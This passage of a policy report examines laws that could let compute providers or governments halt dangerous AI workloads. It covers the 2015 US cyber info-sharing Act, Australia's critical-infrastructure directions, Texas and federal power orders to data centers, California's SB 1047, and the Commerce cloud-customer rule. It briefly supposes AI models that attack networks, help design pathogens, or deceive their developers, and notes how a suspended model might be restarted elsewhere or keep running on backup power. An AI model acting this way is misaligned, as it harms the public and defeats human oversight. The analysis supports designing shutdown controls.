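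The Act gives companies less protection for operating defensive measures than for monitoring. A company may operate a defensive measure on its own systems, or on someone else's with written consent, but WilmerHale notes that the liability protection for monitoring does not extend to this. If a customer claims that a filter violated a surveillance statute, the company can still reply that the Act permitted it. That reply is weaker against a claim that the filter broke a contract, because an agreement between two parties may not count as a "provision of law".

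| What the company does | Does the Act authorize it? | Does the Act bar lawsuits over it? | Does the Act require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors its own systems | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shares an indicator or defensive measure | Yes | Yes | No |
| Operates a defensive measure on its own systems | Yes | No | No |
| Suspends a customer's whole account | Doubtful | No | No |

The last row is doubtful because the Act's definition of a defensive measure excludes anything that makes another party's system or information unusable, or substantially harms it, without that party's consent. A cloud company owns the physical machine, but the customer owns the data and programs on it. The company could argue that a suspension makes the data only temporarily unavailable if the data is preserved, or that the customer consented in its contract. The customer could reply that a service nobody can reach is unusable.

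Suppose a cloud company notices that one customer's machines are probing a hospital's network. The Act protects the company from lawsuits if it inspects the traffic and warns the hospital and the government. To stop the attack, the company would have to block the traffic or freeze the customer's account. The Act permits it to block the traffic but doesn't protect it from lawsuits for doing so. If the company freezes the account, it may have neither permission nor protection under the Act.

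There are good reasons to grant immunity for sharing warnings but not for defensive measures, as Congress did in 2015. The recipient of a warning can check it before acting, whereas a measure that interferes with machines can injure people who have done nothing wrong. If Congress had barred lawsuits over every defensive measure, a careless company could have disrupted someone else's systems and owed nothing. A safe harbor for suspending AI workloads would have to cover the kind of act that Congress left without immunity, and its drafters would have to decide who should pay when a provider is wrong.

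The Act also states that it creates no duty to share information, or to warn anyone or act because of information received. A company faces no liability under the Act for choosing not to participate. The cloud company in the example could receive a detailed warning from the hospital about its customer and still comply with the Act if it did nothing.

### How companies used it

The Department of Homeland Security sent private companies and other organizations about 300,000 unclassified indicators and defensive measures in 2017 and 12 million in 2020, according to WilmerHale. The liability protection was supposed to encourage companies to contribute, but these figures count only what the government sent out.

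The department's inspector general reported in 2024 that the number of indicators passing through its automated exchange had fallen by more than 90% between 2020 and 2022, partly because a federal agency that had been a major contributor stopped using it. The number of participants had also fallen. The liability rules were the same when sharing rose and when it fell, so they can't explain either change. Who took part and whether they thought the exchange was worth using evidently mattered more.

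Totals can also miss the most useful exchanges. Wiley Rein credits the Act with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state-sponsored hackers that broke into American telecommunications networks. Companies worked with the FBI and other agencies to contain the intruders, and their collaboration led to information sharing with 80 other countries. The companies might have cooperated even without the Act's protection, however, since the victims had their own reasons to want the hackers out.

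*Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) cites a report on AI and cybersecurity by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, as finding that experts still want a long-term renewal of the law. Their support reflects how they judge the law's value, but it doesn't show how much sharing would stop without it.

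### Two lapses

Congress has twice let the Act's protections lapse, which unintentionally provided a rough test of their effect. The Act had a ten-year limit and expired on September 30, 2025, just as a spending dispute shut down much of the federal government. The agreement that reopened the government about six weeks later revived the protections through January 30, 2026. They lapsed again for a few days before President Trump signed another extension on February 3. This one ran to September 30, 2026 and left the Act's substance unchanged, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 through September 2026* (2026).

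Any drop in sharing from October 2025 appears to have been limited, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026), although the article gives no figures. Sharing should have dropped sharply that month if fear of lawsuits had been the main thing holding companies back.

Defenders can explain this without conceding that the protection is unnecessary. Companies may have expected Congress to restore it for the missing period, and Wiley Rein describes the February renewal as retroactive to the original expiration date. Six weeks was also too short to redesign a practice built up over ten years. A permanent repeal might have had a much larger effect. The lapse does show that day-to-day sharing can continue for some weeks without guaranteed protection.

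The current extension runs to December 11, 2026. A spending bill passed in September prevented a third lapse, but Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee that Lieberman once led, has blocked a longer renewal, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Paul insists any long-term renewal include a provision on free speech. The 2010 bill also faced persistent concerns about speech, though that bill was compulsory and the current law is voluntary.

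DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reports that banks and utilities are among the businesses asking Congress to extend the liability protections for ten years, through 2035. The House has put such an extension in its annual defense bill, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). Thirty-five business associations wrote that defenders need legal certainty to share information quickly enough to keep up with AI tools that find and exploit software flaws at machine speed. Other industry groups told House leaders in July that a lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, the Treasury Department's new clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, because the administration had said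 that the clearinghouse relies on the Act's protections.

A temporary safe harbor for AI suspensions would have the same weakness, and it would matter more because these decisions are more urgent. A provider deciding whether to halt a model cannot wait a day for its lawyers to check whether the law is in force, as a company sharing a threat report can. It would also be unwise for the provider to assume that Congress will protect it retroactively.

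Congress has since returned to mandatory requirements, but only for reporting. A 2022 law will generally require operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents to the government within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The duty depends on a detailed rule that the government proposed in April 2024. The final version was still under White House review on November 11, 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), so the duty has not taken effect four years after the law passed. Companies have objected to the number of businesses the rule would cover, the cost of complying and the overlap with other reporting rules. A duty to halt paying customers' computing work would affect companies far more than a duty to report.

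### Sharing a warning and halting a customer

The 2015 Act is the best American precedent for a safe harbor in a computer emergency. Congress passed it after compulsory bills had failed, and companies valued its protection enough to lobby for its renewal. But providers might not suspend dangerous workloads as readily as companies share threat information.

A company that shares a cyber threat indicator gives up very little, because it already has the information and the person described is usually an attacker. Once the law removes the risk of a lawsuit and the company has a system for sending reports, little discourages it from sharing. It may also benefit, because other companies' warnings help it protect itself. A compute provider that suspends a customer, however, risks losing that customer's business even if it has immunity, and the main benefit goes to strangers whom the customer's model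 might have harmed.

Halting a workload by mistake is also harder to undo than sharing bad information. Recipients can ignore or correct a wrong internet address, but a provider that halts the wrong workload interrupts a customer's business until it restores service, and people who depend on that business will notice. Even a provider with complete immunity would want much stronger evidence before suspending a customer than before sending a warning.

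Sharing warnings can also be useful when many companies don't take part, because each report helps whoever reads it. Suspending a workload, however, depends on the company that runs it. If that company declines, it doesn't matter whether other providers are willing, and a safe harbor gives officials no way to change the company's decision.

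## Emergency directions already in force: Australian cyber law and American power orders

If a data-center operator declines to act in a serious incident, the Australian government can order it to do so under the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018. An operator that obeys in good faith is immune from claims for damages. Britain is still considering a last-resort power over data centers. U.S. officials can already give data centers orders during a power shortage, but only about how much electricity a site draws and where it comes from. Legislators did not design the Australian or American regime for AI, but both show what a company faces when it receives an emergency order.

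### Australia's emergency powers

The Australian Act covers eleven sectors, including energy, water, health care, and data storage or processing. The Department of Home Affairs argued in 2020 that critical infrastructure had become so interconnected that one disruption could spread across the economy. The next year, the Federal Register of Legislation's *Security Legislation Amendment (Critical Infrastructure) Act 2021* (2021) added emergency powers in Part 3A of the Act, limited to serious cyber security incidents. A 2024 bill extended most of them to serious incidents of every kind, according to a parliamentary committee in the Parliament of Australia's *Security of Critical Infrastructure and Other Legislation Amendment (Enhanced Response and Prevention)*.

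The current text is in the Federal Register of Legislation's *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2026). Before anyone can use the powers, the Minister for Home Affairs must be satisfied that:

- an incident has occurred, is occurring or is imminent;
- it has affected or is likely to affect the availability, integrity, reliability or confidentiality of a critical infrastructure asset;
- there is a material risk of serious harm to Australia's social or economic stability, defense or national security; and
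- no existing regulatory system could provide a practical and effective response.

If the incident relates to a declared national emergency, the minister need not find a risk to stability, defense or security. The Secretary, the civil servant who heads the department, applies for the minister's authorization and then issues the directions. The minister can authorize three kinds of action.

| Power | What it allows | Further conditions | Penalty for refusing |
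|---|---|---|---|
| Information-gathering direction | The Secretary demands information that may help decide whether to use the Act's powers | The demand is proportionate and technically feasible | Civil penalty of 150 penalty units |
| Action direction | The Secretary orders a company to do something or to refrain from it | The company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps; the order is reasonably necessary, proportionate and technically feasible | Criminal offense: two years in prison, 120 penalty units, or both |
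| Intervention request | The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency, acts on the company's systems itself | The incident is a cyber security incident; an action direction would not be practical and effective; the companies responsible are unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps; the prime minister and defense minister agree | Civil penalty of 150 penalty units for denying staff entry or help |

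The minister can authorize more than one of these at once, without trying each in turn, but can authorize an intervention only after concluding that ordering the company to act would not work. The Signals Directorate can then alter or delete programs and data, disconnect computers from a network, or remove them from the building. If the company refuses entry, the agency's staff can go in anyway, and police can use reasonable force against property but not against people.

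Once officials know which company to call and what to tell it, two phone calls could be enough to issue a direction. The minister must decide personally, but if writing would take too long, the Secretary can apply orally, the minister can authorize orally, and the Secretary can give the direction orally. Written records must follow within 48 hours. Before authorizing an action direction, the minister must show the company a draft and give it 24 hours to comment, unless that delay would defeat the purpose.

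The minister's authorization must name the company and specify the exact order, and the Secretary's direction must be identical to that order. If someone restarted a suspended AI model on another provider's machines, the Secretary would need a new authorization naming that provider, which would slow the response. Each authorization lasts at most 20 days, but the minister can issue another when it expires.

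The fine for defying an action direction is small. A penalty unit was worth A$330 in 2025, so the maximum of 120 units came to about A$40,000. Australian courts can usually fine a company up to five times the maximum for an individual, or about A$200,000. A cloud company that earned A$100 million a year from one customer could easily afford that. Elsewhere in the same Act, a telecommunications company that ignores an order to stop supplying a service faces a civil penalty of 2,000 units. A criminal conviction may worry a provider more than the fine, especially if it sells services to governments. In a cyber incident, refusing may also achieve little, because the Signals Directorate can disconnect the machines itself.

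### Which data centers the powers reach

A data center counts as a critical infrastructure asset in its own right only if its owner or operator knowingly uses it wholly or mainly to store or process "business critical data" for a government body or for a company responsible for other critical infrastructure. The Act requires such companies to tell their providers when a service involves this data, so a provider can learn its data center's status before an emergency. Machines outside Australia don't count. A cluster in Sydney that trains models for a private AI developer probably wouldn't qualify.

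Once an incident affects a critical infrastructure asset, the minister can also authorize directions about other assets that relate to any of the eleven sectors, one of which is data storage or processing. If an AI model running on rented machines in Sydney were breaking into a water utility, the utility's systems would be the critical asset, but the minister could probably have the cloud company ordered to suspend the customer whose model was attacking them. The 2010 American bill, S. 3480, was narrower because it bound only the owners of listed systems.

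The powers fit other AI emergencies less well. If a model was helping someone design a pathogen, water systems and banks might keep working normally until people fell ill. Indirect effects count under the Act, so the minister could argue that an epidemic would affect the availability of critical hospitals. That argument would be harder to make before anyone fell ill, when a suspension would do the most good. It would be harder still to justify a suspension if a model had deceived its developers in a laboratory but had not yet affected anyone else's systems.

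### Immunity begins with the direction

A company that complies with an action direction in good faith is not liable for damages. The protection also covers its employees and agents, other companies in its corporate group, and contractors that help it comply. Unlike S. 3480, the Australian Act does not involve an official's certificate and makes no exception for people who suffer physical injury. An Australian patient harmed by a suspension would probably have no claim against the provider that complied with the direction. Like a safe harbor, though, the immunity would not bind foreign courts or compensate the provider for losing a customer.

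Like any compliance immunity, this one begins only with the order, which gives a provider a reason to wait for one. The conditions for a direction strengthen that incentive, because the minister can direct only a company that is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps. A provider that tells officials it will not suspend without a direction counts as unwilling, so the minister can then issue the order that brings the immunity. Careful lawyers might well advise a provider to wait. The wait might last an hour, or a day or more if officials tried persuasion first.

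Another part of the Act shows how to avoid this problem. Certain telecommunications companies have a standing obligation to protect their critical assets as far as is reasonably practicable. They are immune from damages for anything they do in good faith to meet it, even if no official has told them to act, which gives them something close to a safe harbor. Part 3A gives data-center companies no equivalent.

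A provider that thought a direction was wrong would have trouble stopping it in time. The 2021 amendment exempted Part 3A decisions from Australia's main judicial review statute. The provider can still challenge the direction in court by other routes, but it commits an offense if it disobeys in the meantime without taking all reasonable steps to comply.

### What companies and reviewers say

The government considered relying on cooperation instead when it revised the Act in 2024. An analysis published by the Office of Impact Analysis (2024) compared no change, new directions powers, and closer collaboration through a network in which companies and officials share information. One problem it identified was that the regulator could do little when a company would not fix a deficient plan for managing risks. Parliament chose to strengthen the regulator's powers of compulsion, and the resulting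 law lets it order such a company to change its plan, according to Conventus Law.

In 2026 the government proposed to strengthen Part 3 of the Act, which lets the minister order an infrastructure company to do or stop doing something when there is a risk to security. The minister needs an adverse security assessment of the company and must try to negotiate first. The company normally gets at least 28 days to respond to a proposed direction, compared with 24 hours under Part 3A.

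The Department of Home Affairs' *Consultation on proposed amendments to the Ministerial Directions Powers in Part 3* (2026) summarizes 50 written submissions, many of which supported stronger powers on certain conditions. Companies worried that obeying a lawful direction could make them breach contracts, directors' duties or foreign law. When the department proposed a power to order the removal of risky suppliers' products, data-center and cloud companies warned about the effects on customers, interdependent hosted workloads and systems built to operate globally. An order to suspend an AI model would raise the same difficulties and leave much less time to resolve them.

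The department replied that companies would be protected from damages if they complied in good faith, and that the minister would have to consider costs, customers and continuity of service before acting. For orders about risky suppliers, it also offered gradual deadlines and temporary safeguards where a company could not remove a product at once. These measures suit replacing network equipment over several months. In an emergency lasting hours, a company cannot phase in a suspension, so officials would need to know in advance which workloads it could safely stop.

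The companies' conditional support is modest evidence that industry can accept a duty if it comes with immunity. But they were commenting on powers the government expects to use rarely and with consultation, and most were not being asked to switch off a major customer.

*Independent Review of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (Slay, 2026) drew on public submissions, a survey and meetings with more than 600 participants. It found that people regarded the Act as too reactive and too slow for new risks, and that the Act did not explicitly address AI. There was broad support for extending the Act to AI services and the largest cloud providers. The review also criticized weak enforcement and recommended that the government enforce penalties and gain powers to intervene earlier. These criticisms cover the whole Act, so they do not show that Part 3A would be slow in an emergency.

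There is no well-known case of a minister using Part 3A, and Slay cites none in her executive summary. The powers may have influenced companies without an order, since a provider that knows the government can compel it has more reason to agree to a request. Officials may also keep an authorization confidential if disclosure could harm national security. The Secretary must report to Parliament's intelligence and security committee each incident in which the department uses the powers, but outsiders may learn little from that. The Australian regime is therefore good evidence of what a legislature will enact and what companies will tolerate, but little evidence of how well companies comply under pressure.

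### Texas requires the switch in advance

Governments have used emergency powers over electricity much more openly. Data centers consume so much power that a few of them can affect whether a region has enough. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* took effect on June 20, 2025, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025). It applies mainly to large users connected to the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which covers most of the state. The law deals with a shortage in three ways:

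- **A cutoff during blackouts.** Large users that connect directly to the high-voltage network after December 31, 2025 must be ready for the utility to reduce their supply when it has to cut off customers. The utility's plan for doing so includes installing any necessary equipment before the site connects. Critical industrial users and critical natural gas facilities are exempt.
- **An order to use backup power or cut demand.** This applies to sites that request a new or larger connection with a total demand above 75 megawatts, and whose own generators can supply at least half of that demand. ERCOT sets a threshold for warning these sites, before or during a grid emergency. Once it has used nearly all the resources available through the market, it can tell the utility to require each site to run its generators or use less power.
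- **Payment for volunteers.** ERCOT buys reductions in demand from users of at least 75 megawatts before an expected emergency. They get at least 24 hours' notice, and must keep their demand down until the emergency ends or ERCOT can safely let them resume.

Utility Dive describes the law as combining mandatory curtailment with a voluntary program. The program pays participants, whereas a safe harbor only protects a provider from lawsuits. Payment may be more useful than legal protection to a provider that fears losing a customer.

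Under the Texas blackout rule, a new data center can connect to the grid only if the utility has a means of cutting off its power in an emergency. The law sets no specific fine for a site that refuses to reduce its demand, but a fine matters less for newer sites because the utility can cut their power without the company's help. An AI law could likewise require a large cluster to have a tested means of suspension before it opens, when the owner has the strongest reason to agree.

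Texas law gives volunteers 24 hours' notice, but sites with backup generators get only "reasonable notice". Before cutting off a site, the utility must talk to the site "to the extent feasible". The law firm McGuireWoods notes that lawmakers left much of the detail to the state's Public Utility Commission, which opened a project on June 30, 2025 to implement the law.

The law also contains no immunity provision. A data center that reduces its computing to save power must rely on its contracts if customers complain. It gets no relief from environmental rules either, so a site whose diesel generators had reached their emissions limit would have to cut its demand instead of running them.

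### PJM and the data centers' generators

Federal officials have a broader power over electricity under Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets the Energy Secretary order the generation and delivery of power in an emergency. In January 2026, Secretary Chris Wright used it to let PJM Interconnection, the country's largest grid operator, direct large customers to run their backup generators. The order lasted from January 26 to 31, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). PJM's grid serves about 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., according to E&E News' *DOE allows PJM to curtail data center power to prevent blackouts*.

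PJM asked for the same authority during a May heat wave, when many power plants and lines were out of service for maintenance. In its application, PJM (2026) said it wanted data centers to rely on their own generators so it could avoid cutting power to homes. It filed the request on Sunday, May 17, and Wright signed the U.S. Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) the next day.

American grid operators use three levels of energy emergency alert, and at level 3 they may have to impose blackouts. Wright's order let PJM direct backup generators at data centers and other large industrial and commercial sites to run as a last resort before a level 3 alert, or during one. PJM had forecast reserves of less than 5,800 megawatts at the May 18 peak. The order exempted generators serving critical needs, such as those at hospitals, emergency call centers, air traffic control and water treatment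 plants. It expired at the end of May 20.

Several of these features would be useful in an AI emergency. The official could act within a day because PJM had already identified the shortage, written the request and explained which measures it had tried. The official and PJM had also been through the process in January. The Secretary did not need to contact each data center, since PJM could pass on instructions through their existing utilities. The order exempted critical sites, so nobody had to debate each hospital's case during the shortage.

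The order gave data centers no minimum notice. They did not have to install anything, because the order used the generators they already kept for blackouts, and they had time to wind those down after the emergency. PJM had to report to the department within a day of directing any data center to run its generators. The order mentioned no specific penalty for refusing.

Since 2015, section 202(c) has given companies that obey an order narrow immunity, covering violations of environmental law that the order makes necessary. Wright's order still required sites to follow monitoring and reporting rules as far as feasible. It also cited the Act's provisions for recovering costs through electricity rates. It did not protect a data center from its own customers' claims if a generator failed and their computing stopped. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *DOE's Emergency Order Signals New Role for Data Centers'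 Backup Power* (2026), expected companies to pay more attention to these risks when negotiating contracts.

Wright's order permitted PJM to use the generators, but PJM may not have done so. On May 21, the day after the order expired, Gibson Dunn reported no use of it. The American Public Power Association (2026) says backup generation ran in February under three emergency orders issued during unusually cold weather in Florida, but it does not say whether any of it was at data centers. On June 30 Wright signed another order for PJM to cover a heat wave in early July, according to The Energy Mag's *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave* (2026). The orders show that the government can issue commands quickly and repeatedly. They are weaker evidence that data centers obey, and they do not isolate the effect of the immunity.

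### Why a power order is not an AI halt

A data center that switches to backup generators can keep running its workloads. If twenty data centers that each draw 100 megawatts make the switch, the grid has 2,000 more megawatts for other customers. Data centers have little reason to resist such an order, because they pay for fuel and accept some risk of failure, but their customers may notice nothing. An order to suspend an AI developer's workloads would interrupt the service that providers sell, so their mild reaction to power orders is weak evidence of how they would respond to a suspension order.

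Even an order to use less electricity leaves the company to decide what to stop. A provider told to reduce its demand by 50 megawatts could pause a harmless weather model, keep a dangerous one running, and still comply with the order. It could also move work to a data center in another region, which would solve a local power shortage but could leave the dangerous model running.

Officials also could not easily use these powers to stop a dangerous AI model. Section 202(c) covers shortages and other emergencies in the supply of electricity, and the Texas cutoff applies when the grid cannot serve everyone. Even if a utility disconnected a data center, the model might keep running, because backup generators are designed to power the servers when the grid fails. To cut the power completely, someone would have to disable the generators and batteries as well.

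The larger difference is in how officials recognize an emergency. A grid operator can compare forecast demand with available supply in megawatts, and its rules set out what to try at each stage before it cuts anyone off. Engineers may dispute a forecast, but within hours they learn whether it was right. Nobody has a comparable measure of how dangerous an AI model is. A model might use the same amount of power on the day it attacks a bank as on the day before. Australia's law relies instead on a minister's judgment, so it can cover dangers that nobody has measured, but each decision is harder to prepare and easier to dispute.

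An AI law could rely on verifiable events, such as a provider confirming that a customer's machines are breaking into other companies' networks. Officials could agree beforehand whom to call and what to suspend, much as PJM and the Energy Department did for power shortages. This would help least when the first sign of danger is a model that deceives its developer. The developer would then hold the evidence, and even the people who built the model might disagree about what the evidence means.

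## Two American attempts to bind cloud operators: California's SB 1047 and the Commerce Department's customer rule

In 2024 two American proposals addressed compute providers directly and mentioned AI by name. California's SB 1047 would have required the operators of very large clusters to be able to shut a customer down. A federal rule would have required cloud companies to check their foreign customers' identities, report large training runs and, when ordered, refuse or restrict foreign accounts. The governor vetoed the bill, and the administration that proposed the federal rule never finalized it.

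### Which customers SB 1047 covered

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) passed both houses at the end of August. Most of it dealt with developers of "covered models", which at first meant models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost above $100 million, or made by retraining such a model at a cost above $10 million. Section 22604 applied to anyone who operated a computing cluster, which the bill defined as a set of machines with very fast connections and a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ calculations per second.

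Only the largest clusters of 2024 were that powerful. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI processor at the time, performs about 10¹⁵ calculations per second in a number format that developers often use for training, so a cluster needed roughly 100,000 of them to qualify. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ calculations in just under twelve days.

The operator's duties began when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, whether or not the customer meant to train one. The bill did not specify the period over which to measure that use. A customer renting a tenth of the cluster could also reach 10²⁶ calculations in about four months, so an operator would have had to decide whether such a rental counted.

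This trigger was better suited to training than to the emergencies in which a halt is most likely to be urgent, because running a finished model takes far less computing power than training it. A developer could have trained a model on its own machines, then rented a few hundred processors elsewhere to offer it to users, without triggering Section 22604 for the company that supplied them.

### Records and a shutdown capability

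Once a customer met the threshold, the operator needed written policies and procedures to do the following:

- obtain the customer's identity, business purpose, payment details, email address and telephone number;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
- repeat the assessment and validate the information before each later use on that scale;
- keep the internet addresses from which the customer reached or managed the machines, with dates and times;
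- keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the state attorney general on request; and
- have the capability to promptly shut down any resources that the customer was using to train or operate models.

The last item covered every model under the customer's control, including small ones. It did not require the operator to be able to stop one model while leaving the others running, so closing the whole account would probably have been enough. The bill did not define "promptly" and did not require operators to test the shutdown or preserve the customer's data.

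Section 22604 did not specify when an operator should use this capability. The bill required developers, but not operators, to describe in detail the conditions under which they would shut a model down and to consider whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure.

The bill also gave no official the power to order a halt. The attorney general could have sued over a violation and asked a court for an injunction. But Section 22604 required operators to have a working shutdown mechanism without requiring them to use it, so an operator that refused to shut down a customer would not have violated it. If a developer was breaking its own duties, the attorney general could have sought an injunction against the developer, but that would have required a lawsuit and a judge willing to act within hours on evidence that the developer would dispute.

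An operator that violated the section would have faced a civil penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, capped at $10 million for related violations. The maximum first penalty would have been 0.05% of a $100 million contract. The attorney general could also have sought damages, including punitive damages, and these might have mattered much more than the penalties if the lack of a shutdown mechanism had made a disaster worse.

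The bill did not protect an operator that shut down a customer. Section 22608 preserved all rights and remedies under existing law, so a customer who thought a shutdown unjustified could still have sued for breach of contract. The operator could have argued that the legislature must have expected it to use a capability the bill required it to have, but that argument would have been stronger if the bill had specified when to use the capability.

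### The opposition and the veto

Opponents of SB 1047 focused on the bill's duties for developers. They objected to holding a developer responsible for harm that other people did with its model. They also argued that a developer could not shut down copies on other people's machines once it had released a model for anyone to download. The final text met the second objection by limiting a developer's shutdown duty to models it controlled.

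Section 22604 was a minor issue by comparison. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the cluster provisions in an earlier version of the bill as "know your customer" requirements and listed the shutdown capability among them. The official summary at the top of the final bill mentions the operator's customer checks but not its shutdown capability. Some of the largest cloud companies also develop models, so their views on the whole bill are poor evidence of what they thought about this section.

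Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, its entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists it as defunct. In his veto message, Newsom criticized the bill for covering only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

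None of these reasons was specific to cluster operators, but the complaint about size also applies to Section 22604, which used the same threshold. A small model that was good at breaking into networks could have run in a California data center without triggering any of the operator's duties. A legislature could fix this by requiring a shutdown capability for every large rental of AI processors, whatever the customer's purpose. Checking every such customer's intentions would cost more, but the bill could have required the shutdown capability without those checks. California's next frontier AI law, SB 53, left out cluster operators altogether.

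### The federal rule on foreign customers

The federal proposal came from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls. It covered American providers of "infrastructure as a service", meaning processing, storage or networking that customers rent to run their own software. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) carried out two executive orders. The first, signed by President Trump on January 19, 2021, was meant to stop foreign hackers from using American cloud services. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added provisions on large training runs and foreign resellers.

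The department was worried about attackers who rent American machines, attack, and move to other rented machines before investigators can obtain their records. Some rent through foreign resellers that may not know who their customers are. Under the proposed rule, every provider would have needed a written program for identifying its customers. Providers would have collected much the same details as under SB 1047, then verified each foreign customer's identity before opening an account. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have had to verify the identity of any foreigner who owned at least 25% of it or exercised substantial control over it.

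The program had to specify what the provider would do when verification failed, including when it would refuse, restrict, monitor or close an account. Foreign resellers needed similar programs. If a reseller did not fix a problem that its American supplier had found, the supplier had to end the relationship within 30 days.

A provider also had to report, within 15 days, any transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The report would identify the customer and describe the training run, including the estimated number of calculations, the expected start and finish dates and the type of processor. It would also list the customer's measures for protecting the finished model from theft. In one of the department's examples, an American company invests in a foreign AI developer partly by giving it computing credits, and has reason to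 believe the developer will use them to train such a model.

The department left the technical threshold for a later rule. It also defined knowledge broadly, to include awareness that something was highly probable, and it would infer that awareness if a provider deliberately avoided the facts. A provider that couldn't see its customer's code might still have had to report a cluster whose activity looked like a training run.

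These duties did not apply to accounts belonging entirely to Americans. SB 1047 would have covered OpenAI or Anthropic as customers of a qualifying cluster, but the federal rule would not.

### Refusing or restricting an account

Under the proposed rule, the commerce secretary could prohibit providers from opening or keeping accounts for a particular foreign person, or for foreigners in a particular country, or could attach conditions to those accounts. The secretary first needed reasonable grounds to find a pattern of malicious use, or a significant number of malicious users in that country.

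This process would have been far too slow for an emergency. The secretary would have had to consult the secretaries of state, defense, the treasury and homeland security, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence, and then issue a written determination. Providers would then have had 180 days to act on it under the proposed text, or 30 days according to the department's preamble to the same document. Either period would have given attackers time to move to other rented machines, which the department itself said they do quickly.

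The penalties were much more serious than California's. The maximum civil penalty was $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction behind the violation, whichever was greater. A provider that kept a forbidden customer on a $200 million contract could have owed $400 million. A willful violation was a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

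A provider that obeyed would also have had better protection than an operator under SB 1047. The proposed rule contained no immunity clause, but it relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which protects people from liability for what they do in good faith under its regulations and orders. A provider would therefore have had compliance immunity in American courts for closing an account on the secretary's instructions, but probably no immunity for closing one because of its own suspicions.

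The proposal did let providers ask to be excused from the customer identification requirements if they ran an approved program for detecting and deterring abuse. The program had to identify warning signs and respond appropriately, and the proposal listed suspending an account as one such response. The department would also consider whether the provider shared data with other companies and voluntarily helped law enforcement.

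The exemption differed from a safe harbor because it reduced paperwork but gave no protection from lawsuits. It could still have led providers to build the teams and tools needed to suspend service quickly. But the secretary could revoke it at any time, and it did not cover the reports on training runs.

### What the rule would have cost

The department estimated the annualized cost to the whole industry at between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The range is so wide mainly because the department didn't know how many companies resell cloud services. For the lower estimate, it counted 25 providers and assumed that 20 of them would have to set up a program. For the upper estimate, it added all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers, though it thought most of them probably did not resell cloud services.

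The lower estimate also assumed that each provider would open only 100 covered accounts a year and spend $39 checking each one. So few accounts is hard to believe for a company the size of Amazon. If one large provider opened 100,000 foreign accounts a year, checking them at the same price would cost $3.9 million, about fourteen times the department's lower estimate for the entire industry. That would still be a minor expense for such a company.

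The department's cost figures covered only administrative work. They left out business lost when customers gave up on a slow application or chose a foreign provider, which could have cost much more. The department could not quantify the benefits either, but it argued that attacks on American networks were costly enough to justify the rule.

### The objections

Cloud companies and others had raised many of the likely problems in 2021, when the department asked for advice before drafting the rule. It received 21 comments. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, commenters generally supported identity checks, and many supported requirements to keep customer records. But most expected substantial costs, and some thought skilled attackers would evade the checks. Others warned that the mere threat of account restrictions would drive foreign customers to foreign providers.

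The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, developed these objections in response to the 2024 proposal. Its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* agreed with the goal but urged the department to drop both the identity checks and the reports on AI training.

ITIF argued that compliance would be costly because providers would have to check the identity of every customer, including Americans. Otherwise, a foreigner could just claim to be American. Few countries have widely used electronic identification, so staff would have to examine documents in many languages by hand while new customers waited.

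The department had tried to limit this burden. It let each provider design a program to suit its own risks, did not require national identification numbers, and expected to give companies a year to comply. Those choices made the rule cheaper to follow, but they did not solve the problem of customers falsely claiming to be American. The proposal required "reasonable due diligence" on claims of being American, so providers would have to do at least some checking of every customer.

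On privacy, ITIF objected that providers would accumulate scanned identity documents, which hackers might steal. It also doubted that the U.S. Electronic Communications Privacy Act would allow providers to hand customer records to the government as the rule required. The rule would also give European regulators, already suspicious of American access to their citizens' data, another reason to favor local companies.

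ITIF expected law-abiding foreign businesses to choose another provider so that the American government would not learn what they were using cloud services for. Neither ITIF nor the earlier commenters, as the department summarized them, estimated how many would leave. A customer that needed tens of thousands of advanced processors would have had fewer alternatives than one that needed to host a website. The concern is still credible, because a foreign customer has little to gain from reporting to the American government. A power to halt AI workloads would give foreign customers a stronger reason to leave, unless their own governments had a similar power.

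ITIF also questioned whether the rule would catch the right people, because serious attackers use stolen cards, shell companies or accounts taken over from legitimate customers. Its main example was Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that used valid accounts and kept access to some American networks for at least five years. This is a good argument against relying on identity checks to prevent attacks, but it is less persuasive against keeping records for an emergency, when even a record under a false name may help an official find other accounts with the same payment details.

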